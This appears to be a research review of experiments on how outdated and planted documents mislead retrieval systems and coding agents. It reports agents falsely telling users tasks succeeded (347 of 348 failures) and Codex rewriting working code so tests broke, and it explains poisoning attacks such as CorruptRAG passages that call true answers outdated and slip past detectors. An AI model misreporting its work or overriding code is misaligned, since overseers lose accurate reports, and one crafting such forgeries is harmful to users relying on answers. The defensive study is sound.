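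## What outdated documents do to answers and actions: experiments

Researchers measure the effect of an outdated document by keeping the question or task the same and varying whether the document still applies. Their experiments cover passages a model reads before answering, instruction files, files that change while an agent works, and agents' own notes.

### Outdated passages and correct answers

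*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which established guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, medical guidance once recommended beta blockers routinely after certain heart attacks, and later withdrew or narrowed that advice. Each case has a question with a current and a former answer, and each answer has a short supporting document based on a dated official source.

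The researchers first asked each question without a document. They then asked it again with the outdated document in the context. If E is the set of questions that a model answers correctly unaided, its poisoning rate is

P = (questions in E that it gets wrong with the outdated document) / (questions in E)

The rate covers only questions the model got right before seeing the document, and measures how often the document makes the model get them wrong. An unclear answer counts as wrong. Despite the word "poisoning", no attacker is involved, because every document reflects guidance that was once genuine.

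The most detailed comparison used medical questions and two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It varied how the prompt presented the outdated document:

| Presentation of the outdated document | Llama poisoning rate | Qwen poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| With its year only | 30% | 37% |
| With its year and the label "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| With its year and an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
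| With its year, the label and the instruction | 66% | 76% |

The instruction was to follow the documentation if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. A developer might include it so that an assistant relies on company documents instead of its memory. In this test, it roughly doubled the number of right answers the model gave up because of an outdated document.

The instruction also works as intended when the document is current. Given the instruction and current documents, each of six models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. The documents corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that the models had got wrong on their own. The models therefore almost always followed current documents, but they also often followed outdated ones.

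Poisoning rates differed widely between fields. With the label and the instruction, four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters had rates of 66% to 91% in medicine, 41% to 54% in platform policy, 20% to 62% in law and 17% to 35% in software. The larger models were not consistently more resistant.

GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly unaided, yet outdated documents overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). They overturned a much smaller share in the other fields: 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues do not state which prompt they used for this test, but they report it beside the results for the instruction to follow the document, so the 89% should not be compared with the 30% and 37% in the table's first row.

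In these tests, the model gets one short document and cannot search for others. An agent that can search might find the newer guidance, so the rates describe how a model responds after reading one document, not an agent's finished work.

### Dates and stated periods of validity

A document's year shows how old it is but not whether anyone has replaced it. To separate age from validity, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old guidance stopped applying. They showed each model the same outdated document twice and changed only the date of the question, setting it once before the guidance ended and once after.

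In the travel policy example, this would mean giving a model the 2023 policy with a question dated 2024 and again with one dated October 2026. The right answer is 180 euros the first time and 140 the second. The score is

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

where R is the share of questions to which the model gives the old answer. A model that always switches correctly scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0.

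| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt includes only the two dates, the task partly tests memory, because the model isn't told that the guidance changed between them. When the prompt also includes the date the guidance stopped applying, the model only has to compare two dates. The large models did this almost perfectly, but the small ones still failed most of the time.

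Tests of the large models' internals support this reading. Ahmed and colleagues copied the internal state from a run with one question date into a run with the other, and the model's preference between the answers shifted to match the copied date. The components that contributed to this shift also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. The models therefore seem to apply a stated period of validity using a general ability to compare values, without a separate mechanism for detecting outdated documents.

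A model can recognise that a document may be outdated and still use it. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When the prompt told it to follow the outdated documents, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it could answer correctly unaided.

For a company, the practical remedy is to add a line such as "valid until 31 December 2025" to the old travel policy. The end date was probably unknown when the 2023 version was written, so whoever publishes the 2026 version has to add the line. The line also has to appear in every passage of the old policy that the search can return.

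### Ranking newer documents higher

A system can also try to keep outdated documents out of the context. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. It takes the four best matches and gives each document d the score

s(d, q) = 0.5 cos(d, q) + 0.5 r(d) + 0.1 I(d)

Here cos(d, q) is the cosine similarity to the question, r(d) is the document's year scaled from 0 for the oldest in the index to 1 for the newest, and I(d) is 1 if the text contains explicit language about one document superseding another.

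In the earlier example, the 2023 travel policy had a similarity of 0.94 and the 2026 policy 0.91. If these are the oldest and newest documents in the index and neither mentions supersession, the scores become

2023 policy: 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.47

2026 policy: 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.96

The current policy now ranks first by a wide margin, but the re-ranker can also put a policy first before it takes effect. If someone adds a draft for 2027 with a similarity of 0.90, the draft scores 0.95, while the 2026 policy falls to about 0.83 because it is no longer the newest.

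The experiment gave the search one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, re-ranking lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, but the rates were still between 53% and 61%. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Judging by the number of records, these percentages cover all the questions, including those the models got wrong unaided, so they are a looser measure than P.

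Without dates, poisoning fell by 1 to 4 points in three comparisons and rose by 1.1 in the fourth, but none of these changes was significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker did worse than ordinary vector search and never selected the current document. Companies can easily create this problem, since copying an old policy into a new folder may give the file a recent date.

### How much outdated material retrieval can tolerate

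Retrieval raises accuracy if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. From the rates above, we can roughly estimate what share of retrieved documents must be outdated before retrieval lowers accuracy. Let a be the share of questions a model answers correctly without retrieval, s the share of retrieved documents that are outdated, u the share of wrong answers that a current document corrects, and P the poisoning rate.

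The calculation assumes that each question comes with one document, that current documents break no right answers, and that outdated documents repair no wrong ones. It also assumes that outdated documents turn up equally often for questions the model knows and questions it does not. Retrieval then repairs a share (1 − a)(1 − s)u of all answers and breaks a share a·s·P, so accuracy rises when

(1 − a)(1 − s)u > a·s·P

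Solving for s gives

s < (1 − a)u / ((1 − a)u + aP)

For example, if u = 0.97 and P = 0.35 (between the two neutral rates), the limit for a model that is right 80% of the time unaided is 0.194 / (0.194 + 0.28), or about 41%.

| Unaided accuracy a | Limit on outdated share, P = 0.35 | Limit on outdated share, P = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 73% | 56% |
| 0.80 | 41% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 13% | 6% |

These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. The middle column also combines results from different prompts. Ahmed and colleagues measured u with the instruction to follow the document, but the 0.35 comes from prompts without it. The last column uses a poisoning rate measured with the instruction, so its inputs match better.

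The more questions a model can already answer correctly, the more answers outdated documents can spoil and the fewer errors current documents can correct, so fewer outdated documents are enough to make its answers worse overall. Some models are already in the upper part of this range on public facts. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered 87% of the medical questions correctly unaided.

For facts that only the company holds, such as the hotel limit, a is close to zero, so retrieval improves accuracy even if most of the documents are outdated. But outperforming a model with no information about the company is a low standard. If a quarter of the retrieved policies are outdated, about a quarter of the answers will still be wrong.

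### Instruction files that contradict the code

Ghimire and Damian left open whether an agent would follow a written rule or existing code that breaks it, as in the project that had banned the MUI library but still used it. In later experiments, agents almost always followed the written rule.

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written standard that contradicted the working code in the same project. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every disputed point, even when it required the worse practice. For example, the standard required storing money as floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors, while the code used whole cents.

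A further comparison tested whether a bad standard is worse than none. Agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard matched the good code, 33% when they had only the code as a guide, and 0% when the standard required the worse form. The code alone was therefore a weaker guide than a programmer might hope, and an outdated standard removed even that benefit.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested newer models and looked for a remedy. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the code consistently used another. For example, a file might ask for print to report progress while the code used logging, a more flexible tool for the same purpose. Each project came with a request for a new feature that required four or five such choices but did not mention conventions. The study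 covered 16 kinds of choice and tested each with the two conventions both ways round, so a general preference for logging, for example, could not explain the result.

Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project twice with the ordinary files and twice with the remedy, for 320 runs. Without the remedy, 90.1% of choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code.

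Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 final replies but still mostly followed the file. In one reply, it said the existing modules went against CLAUDE.md, treating the code as at fault. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those runs the project's original tests then failed. In one case, it replaced named constants with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import the constants.

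Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that hidden text in a web page cannot take control of an agent. The same training would give an outdated line in AGENTS.md more authority than the code it once described.

The proposed remedy is to add one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all projects. The sentence tells the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices matched the code and Codex no longer rewrote working modules. The share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

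This result fits the explanation but does not prove it. An agent that follows the most specific instruction available would behave the same way. An agent might also take the file as describing what the team wants the code to become, and nothing in these projects indicated which source was newer.

That ambiguity limits the remedy. Following the code was always right in the 40 projects because the instruction file was the outdated source in all of them. In the MUI project the file was right, so the sentence would lead an agent to keep using the library that the team was trying to remove. The second half of the sentence is safer, because a list of inconsistencies helps whichever source is wrong. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs with the sentence. A developer can then correct the file or mark the rule as a goal for new code.

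### Commands and folders that no longer exist

An outdated convention can change the finished program, but an outdated path usually causes an error that the agent can work around. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, using three outdated lines from real projects. One gave a test command for a folder that had moved, another named a file's old location, and the third described how to add a component in a folder that no longer existed.

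Claude Code attempted 22 bug fixes with each line left outdated, corrected or removed. With two models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, this gave 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path:

| Instruction | Outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

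The agents used a line in the document when the task led them to it. Every fix to the project with the outdated test command ended with a test, so agents reached that command in nearly every run. None of the bugs in the third project required the file whose location was listed incorrectly, and no agent looked for it.

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the file contained, so the outdated lines had little effect on the success rate. Sonnet needed a median of 7.8 tool calls with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Mehtiyev and colleagues found no reliable difference for Haiku or for the other two lines.

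The harness also recorded the failed test command as a success. The test program found no folder, ran no tests and reported an error, but the agents passed its output through a second command that kept only the first or last few lines. The harness recorded the result of that second command, which worked. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

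In 130 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, the agent still reached the right place, usually by searching the project for the new folder. In those runs, agents mentioned the mismatch in only 21 final replies and never suggested correcting the instruction. No agent edited the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Developers have a reason to correct a dead path in an instruction file only if they hear about the error, and here they seldom would.

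Deleting the outdated line only partly solved the problem. In 20 runs, the agents guessed from the structure of the code that new components belonged in the old folder. Sonnet also needed as many tool calls without a test command as with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. A useful command is therefore worth correcting. Deletion makes more sense for a coding convention that the team has abandoned, since agents can then at least use the code as a guide.

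### Files that change after an agent reads them

A document can be correct when an agent opens it and outdated a few minutes later. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) demonstrates this with an online shop that offers free shipping above a certain order value. An agent reads a threshold of 100 in the configuration file, and someone then lowers it to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no, because its context still contains the old number.

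They define the problem formally. Let oᵢ be the text an agent received when it read a source R at step i. At a later step j, that text is stale if

oᵢ is still in the context, and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

where readⱼ(R) is what the agent would get if it read the source again. The definition covers any source that can change, including a database or a chat channel.

The proposed remedy, Concord, is a layer between the harness and the files. It records which file and lines each piece of text in the context came from. When a file changes, Concord finds the affected text. After a small edit, it updates the text in place, so the agent's next model call would contain a threshold of 50. After a larger edit, it removes the old text and prompts the agent to reread the file.

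Liu and colleagues tested Concord on 40 general-knowledge questions with the source texts stored as files. They altered a key sentence, waited for the agent to read it and then restored the original. The right answer depended on the restored text. They compared Concord with leaving the context alone, with a short alert that a file had changed, and with a tool that showed the old and new text and blocked the answer until the agent had used it. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 40:

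| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Tool showing the change | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when the files did not change, so the errors came from the altered text. Across the three models, Concord also used 46% fewer tokens than the tool that showed the change.

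The alerts helped mainly when they led the agent to reread the file. GLM was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread a file after an alert. When it didn't reread the file, it was right in 2 of 8 cases where the alert was visible earlier and 4 of 14 where the alert appeared only as GLM tried to answer.

Concord's perfect score reflects a favourable setting. The prototype detects only edits made through one tool, so it would miss a change that a developer saved from an ordinary text editor. The experiment also started with an altered sentence that had never been true, whereas a real outdated file was once correct. And Concord repairs only the text it tracks, so if the agent has already written "orders under 100 pay for shipping" in its plan, that conclusion remains after the number changes.

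*StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a similar approach for agents that edit office files. Its harness computes a short code, called a hash, from each file's content and compares the hashes after each batch of edits. If a file has changed, the extracted text that the agent reads must either match the new version or be labeled as stale. This prevents an agent from editing a spreadsheet and then relying on text extracted before the edit.

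### Notes and habits from earlier tasks

An agent's own experience can also become outdated. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated calendar, task list and mail service. Each of six models completed a task and then received a similar one, but in some runs the service had changed unannounced in between.

In one run, the calendar service had renamed its participant field from "attendees" to "guests". The agent's current tool definition listed "guests", but the agent wrote "attendees", as it had in the earlier task. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event without participants. The agent then told the user it had scheduled the meeting.

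When the documentation fully described the current service, agents without earlier experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%, and reported success in 347 of their 348 failures. When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 or 4 was highest, experience mattered more. Without experience, agents succeeded in 63% of these tasks, compared with 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience.

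The experienced agents failed mainly because they stopped checking the documentation. At most 6% of their runs searched it before the first attempt. Replacing the earlier conversation with notes in a memory file reduced the loss but did not remove it, because 60% to 73% of the files contained the old field or value.

Telling agents about the change did little. With complete documentation, a version number and an update notice raised success from 46% to 50%. An instruction to check the documentation raised it to 99% when placed beside the user's request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the system prompt. When the documentation omitted the meaning of the value, agents read it as instructed but succeeded only 25% of the time.

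Having the agent read back what the service had stored worked more broadly, raising success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. But it took an average of 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, compared with about 3 for an agent with valid experience. As with the file alerts, warning the agent helped much less than having it check the current state again.

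Some memory systems save facts instead of past actions, and they may retrieve several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 facts that had changed over time, such as which team a player belonged to. Two ways of deciding what to keep in memory returned the same first result for every test question, but when the results carried no dates, accuracy differed between them by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for another. The difference must have come from the other results the search returned, so a test that checks only whether the first result is current would miss it.

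*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an obsolete fact could override a correction even when the search returned both. The experiment used two Qwen models and artificial data, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. The paper recommends marking superseded facts as inactive while keeping a record of where they came from and when they were valid.

The wording of a correction can matter too. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested a small Llama model that reused its saved processing of a text instead of rereading it. When a correction accompanied the outdated material, the model used it for only about a third of questions that required combining two facts, but for more than nine-tenths if the correction named the question it answered. The model adopted false corrections worded this way nearly as readily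 as true ones, so the wording could also help someone plant a false answer.

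## What deliberately false documents do: experiments

Someone who plants a false document can word it to influence both the search and the model, whereas an outdated policy misleads an agent only by accident. Experiments on knowledge-base poisoning measure how much difference the deliberate wording makes. Early experiments used short factual questions, and newer ones test agents that plan their work from what they read.

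### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out what a planted passage has to achieve. An attacker picks a question Q and a wrong answer R, then writes a passage P that must meet two conditions:

Retrieval: P is among the k passages that the search returns for Q

Generation: the model answers R when its context contains Q and P alone

To meet the retrieval condition, P must be more similar to the question than the kth best genuine passage. In the travel policy example, the two genuine passages scored 0.94 and 0.91. If the harness passes on only the top passage, a forged policy with a 400-euro limit must score above 0.94 to reach the model. If it passes on two, a score above 0.91 is enough. Retrieving more passages therefore makes it easier for a forgery to get in, but also gives the model more genuine text to compare it with.

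To succeed, a planted text must both appear in the search results and lead the model to give the attacker's answer. A text that merely repeats the question matches it very well but contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted such texts, the texts filled every place in the search results, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions. Strings optimised to steer the model succeeded on only 2%, because the search almost never returned them.

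Each passage in the full attack had one part for each condition. The researchers planted five of these passages per question in a database of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and the search returned five passages for each question. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 questions. In this version of the test, the attacker could not read the database or query the search system or the model.

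### From five planted passages to one

The 97% figure comes from an easy test. On average, 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were planted, so the model had almost no genuine text to compare them with. The experiment mostly measured whether a model accepts what its sources say when they all agree.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 50 questions from the same collection, Natural Questions, on a database without planted text. For most questions, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer, so five planted passages would outnumber the genuine evidence. With one PoisonedRAG passage per question, the attack's success rate fell to between 52% and 75%, depending on the model and how much the attacker knew about the search system.

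Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CorruptRAG, also uses one passage per question, but it succeeded 85% to 97% of the time with four GPT models. The passage gives the wrong answer and describes the correct one as outdated. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, which the researchers say is easy to get by asking the system beforehand. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference.

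Such a passage imitates a genuine notice that newer information has replaced an old document. This is a problem for the remedies in the previous section. The re-ranker that Ahmed and colleagues tested gives extra points to text about one document superseding another, and it would give a forged notice the same points as a real one. A system that relies on these notices needs a way to check who wrote them.

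Filters that look for hidden commands also miss this kind of forgery. In one test, a language model used as a detector caught 95% of passages containing instructions on what to answer, but only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages. In the CorruptRAG test, it flagged harmless passages at twice that rate, 20%. Adding correct information to the context reduced the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time.

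### One false passage and four system designs

These tests all used a single search followed by a single answer. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested whether other designs resist a false passage better. The test used 921 encyclopedia questions for which the search normally found a correct passage among its top ten. GPT-5-mini ran all four designs:

- The single-search system put the top ten passages into one prompt.
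- The agent could reword its search, repeat it and open individual documents.
- The debate system gave each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argued over several rounds, and another call to the model wrote the final answer.
- The recursive reader received every passage from any article that appeared in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages. It wrote code to filter and compare them, and called the model again on selected parts.

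Each design answered every question three times: with no false passage, with a plainly written one in the style of an encyclopedia, and with one produced by the CorruptRAG method. Both false passages supported the same wrong answer. The attack rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly when there was no false passage:

| Design | Correct with no false passage | Attack success, plain passage that was retrieved | Attack success, CorruptRAG passage | Median time per question |
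|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 6.4 s |
| Agent that searches repeatedly | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 11.0 s |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 336.9 s |
| Recursive reading | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 79.5 s |

The design made a large difference even with the same model. The agent was fooled about half as often as the single search by the CorruptRAG passage, and less than a third as often by a plain false passage that the search had retrieved. It took less than twice as long as the single search.

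The single-search results also show how the two conditions combine. Across all 921 questions, the search returned the plain passage 61.5% of the time. When it did, the attack succeeded 52.1% of the time. (The 49.3% in the table is lower because it leaves out questions the system already got wrong.) The expected overall success rate is therefore

0.615 × 0.521 ≈ 0.32, or 32%

The measured rate was 32.8%. The remaining 0.8 points correspond to about 2% of the questions where the search missed the passage. On that 2%, the model apparently gave the planted answer without having seen it.

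CorruptRAG passages were retrieved almost every time and succeeded on 83.0% of questions, 50.2 percentage points more than plain passages. To find out why, Korn compared the two attacks on questions where the search had returned both passages, so any difference had to come from the text itself. By this measure, wording accounted for 32.2 points of the gap and more frequent retrieval for the other 18.0. For the agent, wording accounted for 30.2 points of the 34.5-point gap. Making forgeries harder to retrieve would therefore remove only part of a well-worded forgery's advantage.

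The agent's advantage seems to come partly from comparing sources. When asked who became chief executive of Wipro in 2016, the agent reported that several documents named Abidali Neemuchwala and one named someone else, and it chose the name most of them gave. The single-search system gave the planted name without comment.

But when the agent gave a wrong answer, it repeated the forgery's language about outdated or incorrect sources 63% of the time, compared with 34% for the single search. Korn suggests that searching repeatedly exposes the agent to more of the attacker's language. The agent may also repeat such phrases more often simply because it describes its search in its answers.

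### How much the comparison can show

The success rates partly depend on how the scoring treats undecided answers. Korn counts an attack as successful when the response contains the planted answer but not the correct one, and says that this counts only systems that were really fooled. The reported success rate of the CorruptRAG attack against the debate system was 51.9% across all questions, or 478 of 921 responses, but the system gave or leaned towards a wrong answer in only 14 of the 921. Nearly all of the 478 must therefore have offered both answers without choosing.

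If we count only wrong answers, the agent and the recursive reader are nearly tied, with 270 and 269, while the single search gave 668. The agent's higher attack success rate therefore comes largely from hedging, which it did in 18.2% of its responses, compared with 1.5% for the recursive reader. The wrong-answer counts include ordinary mistakes, which were more common for the recursive reader. Compared with the runs without a false passage, the share of wrong answers rose by about 27 percentage points for the agent and 22 for the recursive reader.

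An employee who learns that one document allows 140 euros for a hotel and another allows 400 can ask a colleague which is correct. If the system's answer gives only the 400 euro limit, she has no reason to check.

The debate result is weak evidence about debate as a method. Even without a false passage, the system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions. Korn rebuilt an existing design with a different model, and the copies saw each other's full replies instead of summaries. In the published examples, the final answer gave one copy's claim the same weight as the opposing claim of several others.

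Recursive reading has a different confound, the amount of text. The false passage was one of about 2,600 for the recursive reader and one of ten for the single search. The recursive reader may have done better because it compared passages more carefully, because it had more correct evidence, or both. Korn notes that the recursive reader was fooled less even though its context contained the plain false passage more often (94.5% of the time), and takes this to suggest that dilution is not the whole explanation. But a passage can be present and still have little influence among thousands of others.

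A fairer test would give the same passages to a system that reads them all at once. About 90% of these collections were too long for GPT-5-mini, so the test would need either a model with a larger context window or a smaller set of documents.

GPT-5-mini is also a small model, and older than those in the experiments on outdated instruction files. A stronger model might judge sources better in every design, which could narrow the gaps between designs. The forgeries were not adapted to any one design, so an attacker who knew which design a company used might fool the model more often. The results are good evidence that design affects how often this model is fooled, but not that the exact percentages would hold for current products.

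### False guides and the plans of security agents

An agent that believes a false document may also do the wrong work. Park and colleagues wrote false guides to mislead agents that look for weaknesses in software. They used 11 puzzles from a security training site and 11 real vulnerabilities. They counted a guide as adopted if the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in that guide.

When agents adopted a guide, it changed their plans. Some dismissed a real weakness as harmless, some pursued one that did not exist, and others identified the right weakness but chose a method that could not work. For a company that uses such an agent to check its own software, dismissing a real weakness is probably the most worrying outcome, because the weakness would stay in place.

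The results for real vulnerabilities depended on what the model could have learned in training. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about all three well-documented cases, such as Log4Shell, a widely publicised flaw from 2021. It adopted the false claims about seven of the eight vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. It rejected the claim about the eighth based on its knowledge of how that part of the software worked, although an earlier Claude model had adopted the same claim.

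Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agent can check. If S is the material in front of the agent, such as source code, and K is what the model knows from training, a false claim falls into one of three groups:

| Evidence available to the agent | Typical result |
|---|---|
| S can settle the claim | Rejected |
| S cannot settle it, but K can | Depends on the model |
| Neither can settle it | Adopted |

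The third group consisted mostly of claims about how other software behaves while running. The code at hand does not show this, so even a better model that knows more cannot find the evidence there.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it independently. The researchers assigned the real vulnerabilities to groups partly by whether the agent had adopted the claim, so the close match between groups and outcomes partly results from how they formed the groups. A stronger test would classify each claim before running the agent.

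In some full runs, the researchers also removed correct guides, leaving only the false one. When they compared models under such conditions, Claude adopted the false guide in all five puzzles tested, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each did so in all nine. These results do not show how often agents would be fooled if correct documents were also available.

In the puzzles, when Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not, adoption fell from 100% to about zero in the five cases they tested. The agent could then fall back on the source code. Without such a fallback, the instruction might make an agent more cautious but could not supply the right answer. Similarly, retrieving several sources helped only when some of them were correct.

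### False entries in a company database

Agents also look up facts in databases, which return records instead of prose. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores items and the relationships between them. The graph's roughly 42 million items described a large body of company code, including which functions call which others.

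In the main scenario, the researchers added three false entries that together made it appear that a program cleaned users' input before passing it to a database, although the cleaning function did not exist. They then asked the agent whether the program was protected against SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input runs as a database command. Without the false entries, the agent had correctly replied that it could not confirm any protection.

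The researchers ran the test 30 times on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using a tool that returned the false entries. One run timed out, and they scored the model as accepting the claim in the other 269. Repeating the test with a live database gave similar results. A second scenario, with a fake new version of a software package, fooled the models in all 270 runs.

These totals depend heavily on the question and the scoring. When the models were asked for a general analysis of the program's security instead of a yes or no, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false claim in 3% of runs, GPT-5-mini in 7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55%. In the main test, six of Claude's 30 answers accepted the claim but added caveats. Under a stricter rule that doesn't count those six as acceptances, its acceptance rate was 80%.

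Better forgeries also succeeded more often. In a test of three models, none accepted entries with suspicious names. Entries with sensible names but other warning signs succeeded in 15% to 32% of runs, and a competent forgery succeeded every time. In another scenario, the false entries presented insecure code as established practice, and the models accepted it at most 20% of the time. Their general knowledge was enough to identify insecure code, but not to verify whether a particular company had written a particular function.

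How the entries reached the model could also change the result. GPT-5.1 never accepted the claim when the researchers pasted the data into the user's message, but always did when the same data came from a tool. To explain their results on outdated instruction files, Xu and Wu proposed that models give tool output less authority than instructions. This is compatible with the GPT-5.1 result, because a model can give little weight to commands in tool output and still accept its factual claims.

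A second source helped much more than a general warning. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a second tool, which searched the source code and found no such function. Claude and Gemini then stopped accepting the false claim without question, while GPT-5-mini still accepted it without question in 25% of valid runs. This test had only ten runs per model, and the second tool clearly contradicted the claim. Telling models in the system prompt to distrust external data had no measurable effect. Asking them to review their answer critically made them doubt true entries as often as false ones.

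Most of these tests measure only what the agent concludes. They do not show that an agent would go on to approve unsafe code, or that a human reviewer would fail to notice. None of the tests compared agents with people, who might believe the same entries if they had only the database to rely on.

### What the attacker needs to be able to do

All of these experiments start after the attacker has got the false text into the knowledge base. The chance that a planted document causes a wrong answer can be written as

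P(wrong answer) = P(planted) × P(retrieved | planted) × P(adopted | retrieved)

The formula leaves out wrong answers that would have happened anyway. The experiments measure one or both of the last two terms and set the first to 1. An attack success rate of 82% therefore does not estimate how likely a company is to be deceived.

How realistic it is for an attacker to plant a false document depends on the workspace. Zou and colleagues consider edits to Wikipedia, fake news sites and an insider who adds text to a company's private knowledge base. In Park and colleagues' scenario, the attacker only has to publish a guide somewhere public that security agents search, and each guide took 30 to 60 minutes to write. But they tested the guides in a private copy of the knowledge base, so the experiment does not show that a publicly posted guide would have reached anyone's agent.

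In the database that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied, anyone who could log in and use the tools could also change the data, because the tools connected to the database through a shared session that did not enforce separate permissions for each user. In a company wiki, any employee who can edit a page can add a false statement, and so can an outsider who takes over that employee's account. An agent with permission to edit can widen access further, as in the BudgetBot example.

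An insider would not need special skill to fool these systems. Korn's plain passages, written without any attempt to influence the search, fooled the single-search system on about a third of the questions and the agent on 11.4%.

The attacker often has to know the question as well. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 33 assume a fixed target that the attacker knows in advance. The rest study attacks with broader aims, such as influencing answers to future questions or extracting unknown records. Some questions are easy to predict, though. Employees will ask about the hotel limit sooner or later, for example, and in much the same words.

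Researchers have done less work on defending this first step. Only four of the 56 defence papers in the survey focus mainly on protecting the knowledge base, for example by checking where text came from before adding it. Many others try to filter out unusual text later, which is difficult when a forgery is fluent and on topic.

### Encyclopedia questions and company facts

When a model answers encyclopedia questions, it may have learned the right answer in training, and several passages may support that answer. It may have neither advantage in a workspace. Korn acknowledges that GPT-5-mini had probably already learned many of the answers, which would have made the attacks look less effective than they would be on unfamiliar facts.

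A company's hotel limit may appear in only one current document. If someone adds a forged policy with a different limit, an agent that follows the majority finds one document for each. If three old copies of the 2023 policy are still in the workspace, most of the documents give the outdated limit. Following the majority worked in the case of Wipro's chief executive, but it could fail here even if the agent searched thoroughly.

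Park and colleagues found a difference between well-known and recent vulnerabilities that supports the same conclusion, since private facts, like recent vulnerabilities, are absent from training. This evidence is only indirect, because their false guides often had no competing documents and concerned technical claims. None of these experiments tested forged policies among a company's ordinary documents.

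Companies also have information that the encyclopedia tests did not provide, because a shared drive usually records who created and changed each file. Fewer people can write to the drive than to a public website. The record helps an agent only if the harness passes it on or uses it to decide which documents to retrieve. Even then, a file changed through a compromised account would appear to come from a trusted author.

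A company may also have a second source that is harder to alter. If the booking portal rejects hotels above 140 euros, an agent that can query the portal has a reason to doubt a policy that sets the limit at 400 euros, much as the source code gave agents a reason to doubt the false database entries. The check would fail if the portal took its limit from the same forged document.

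## Attacks through documents shown on products in use

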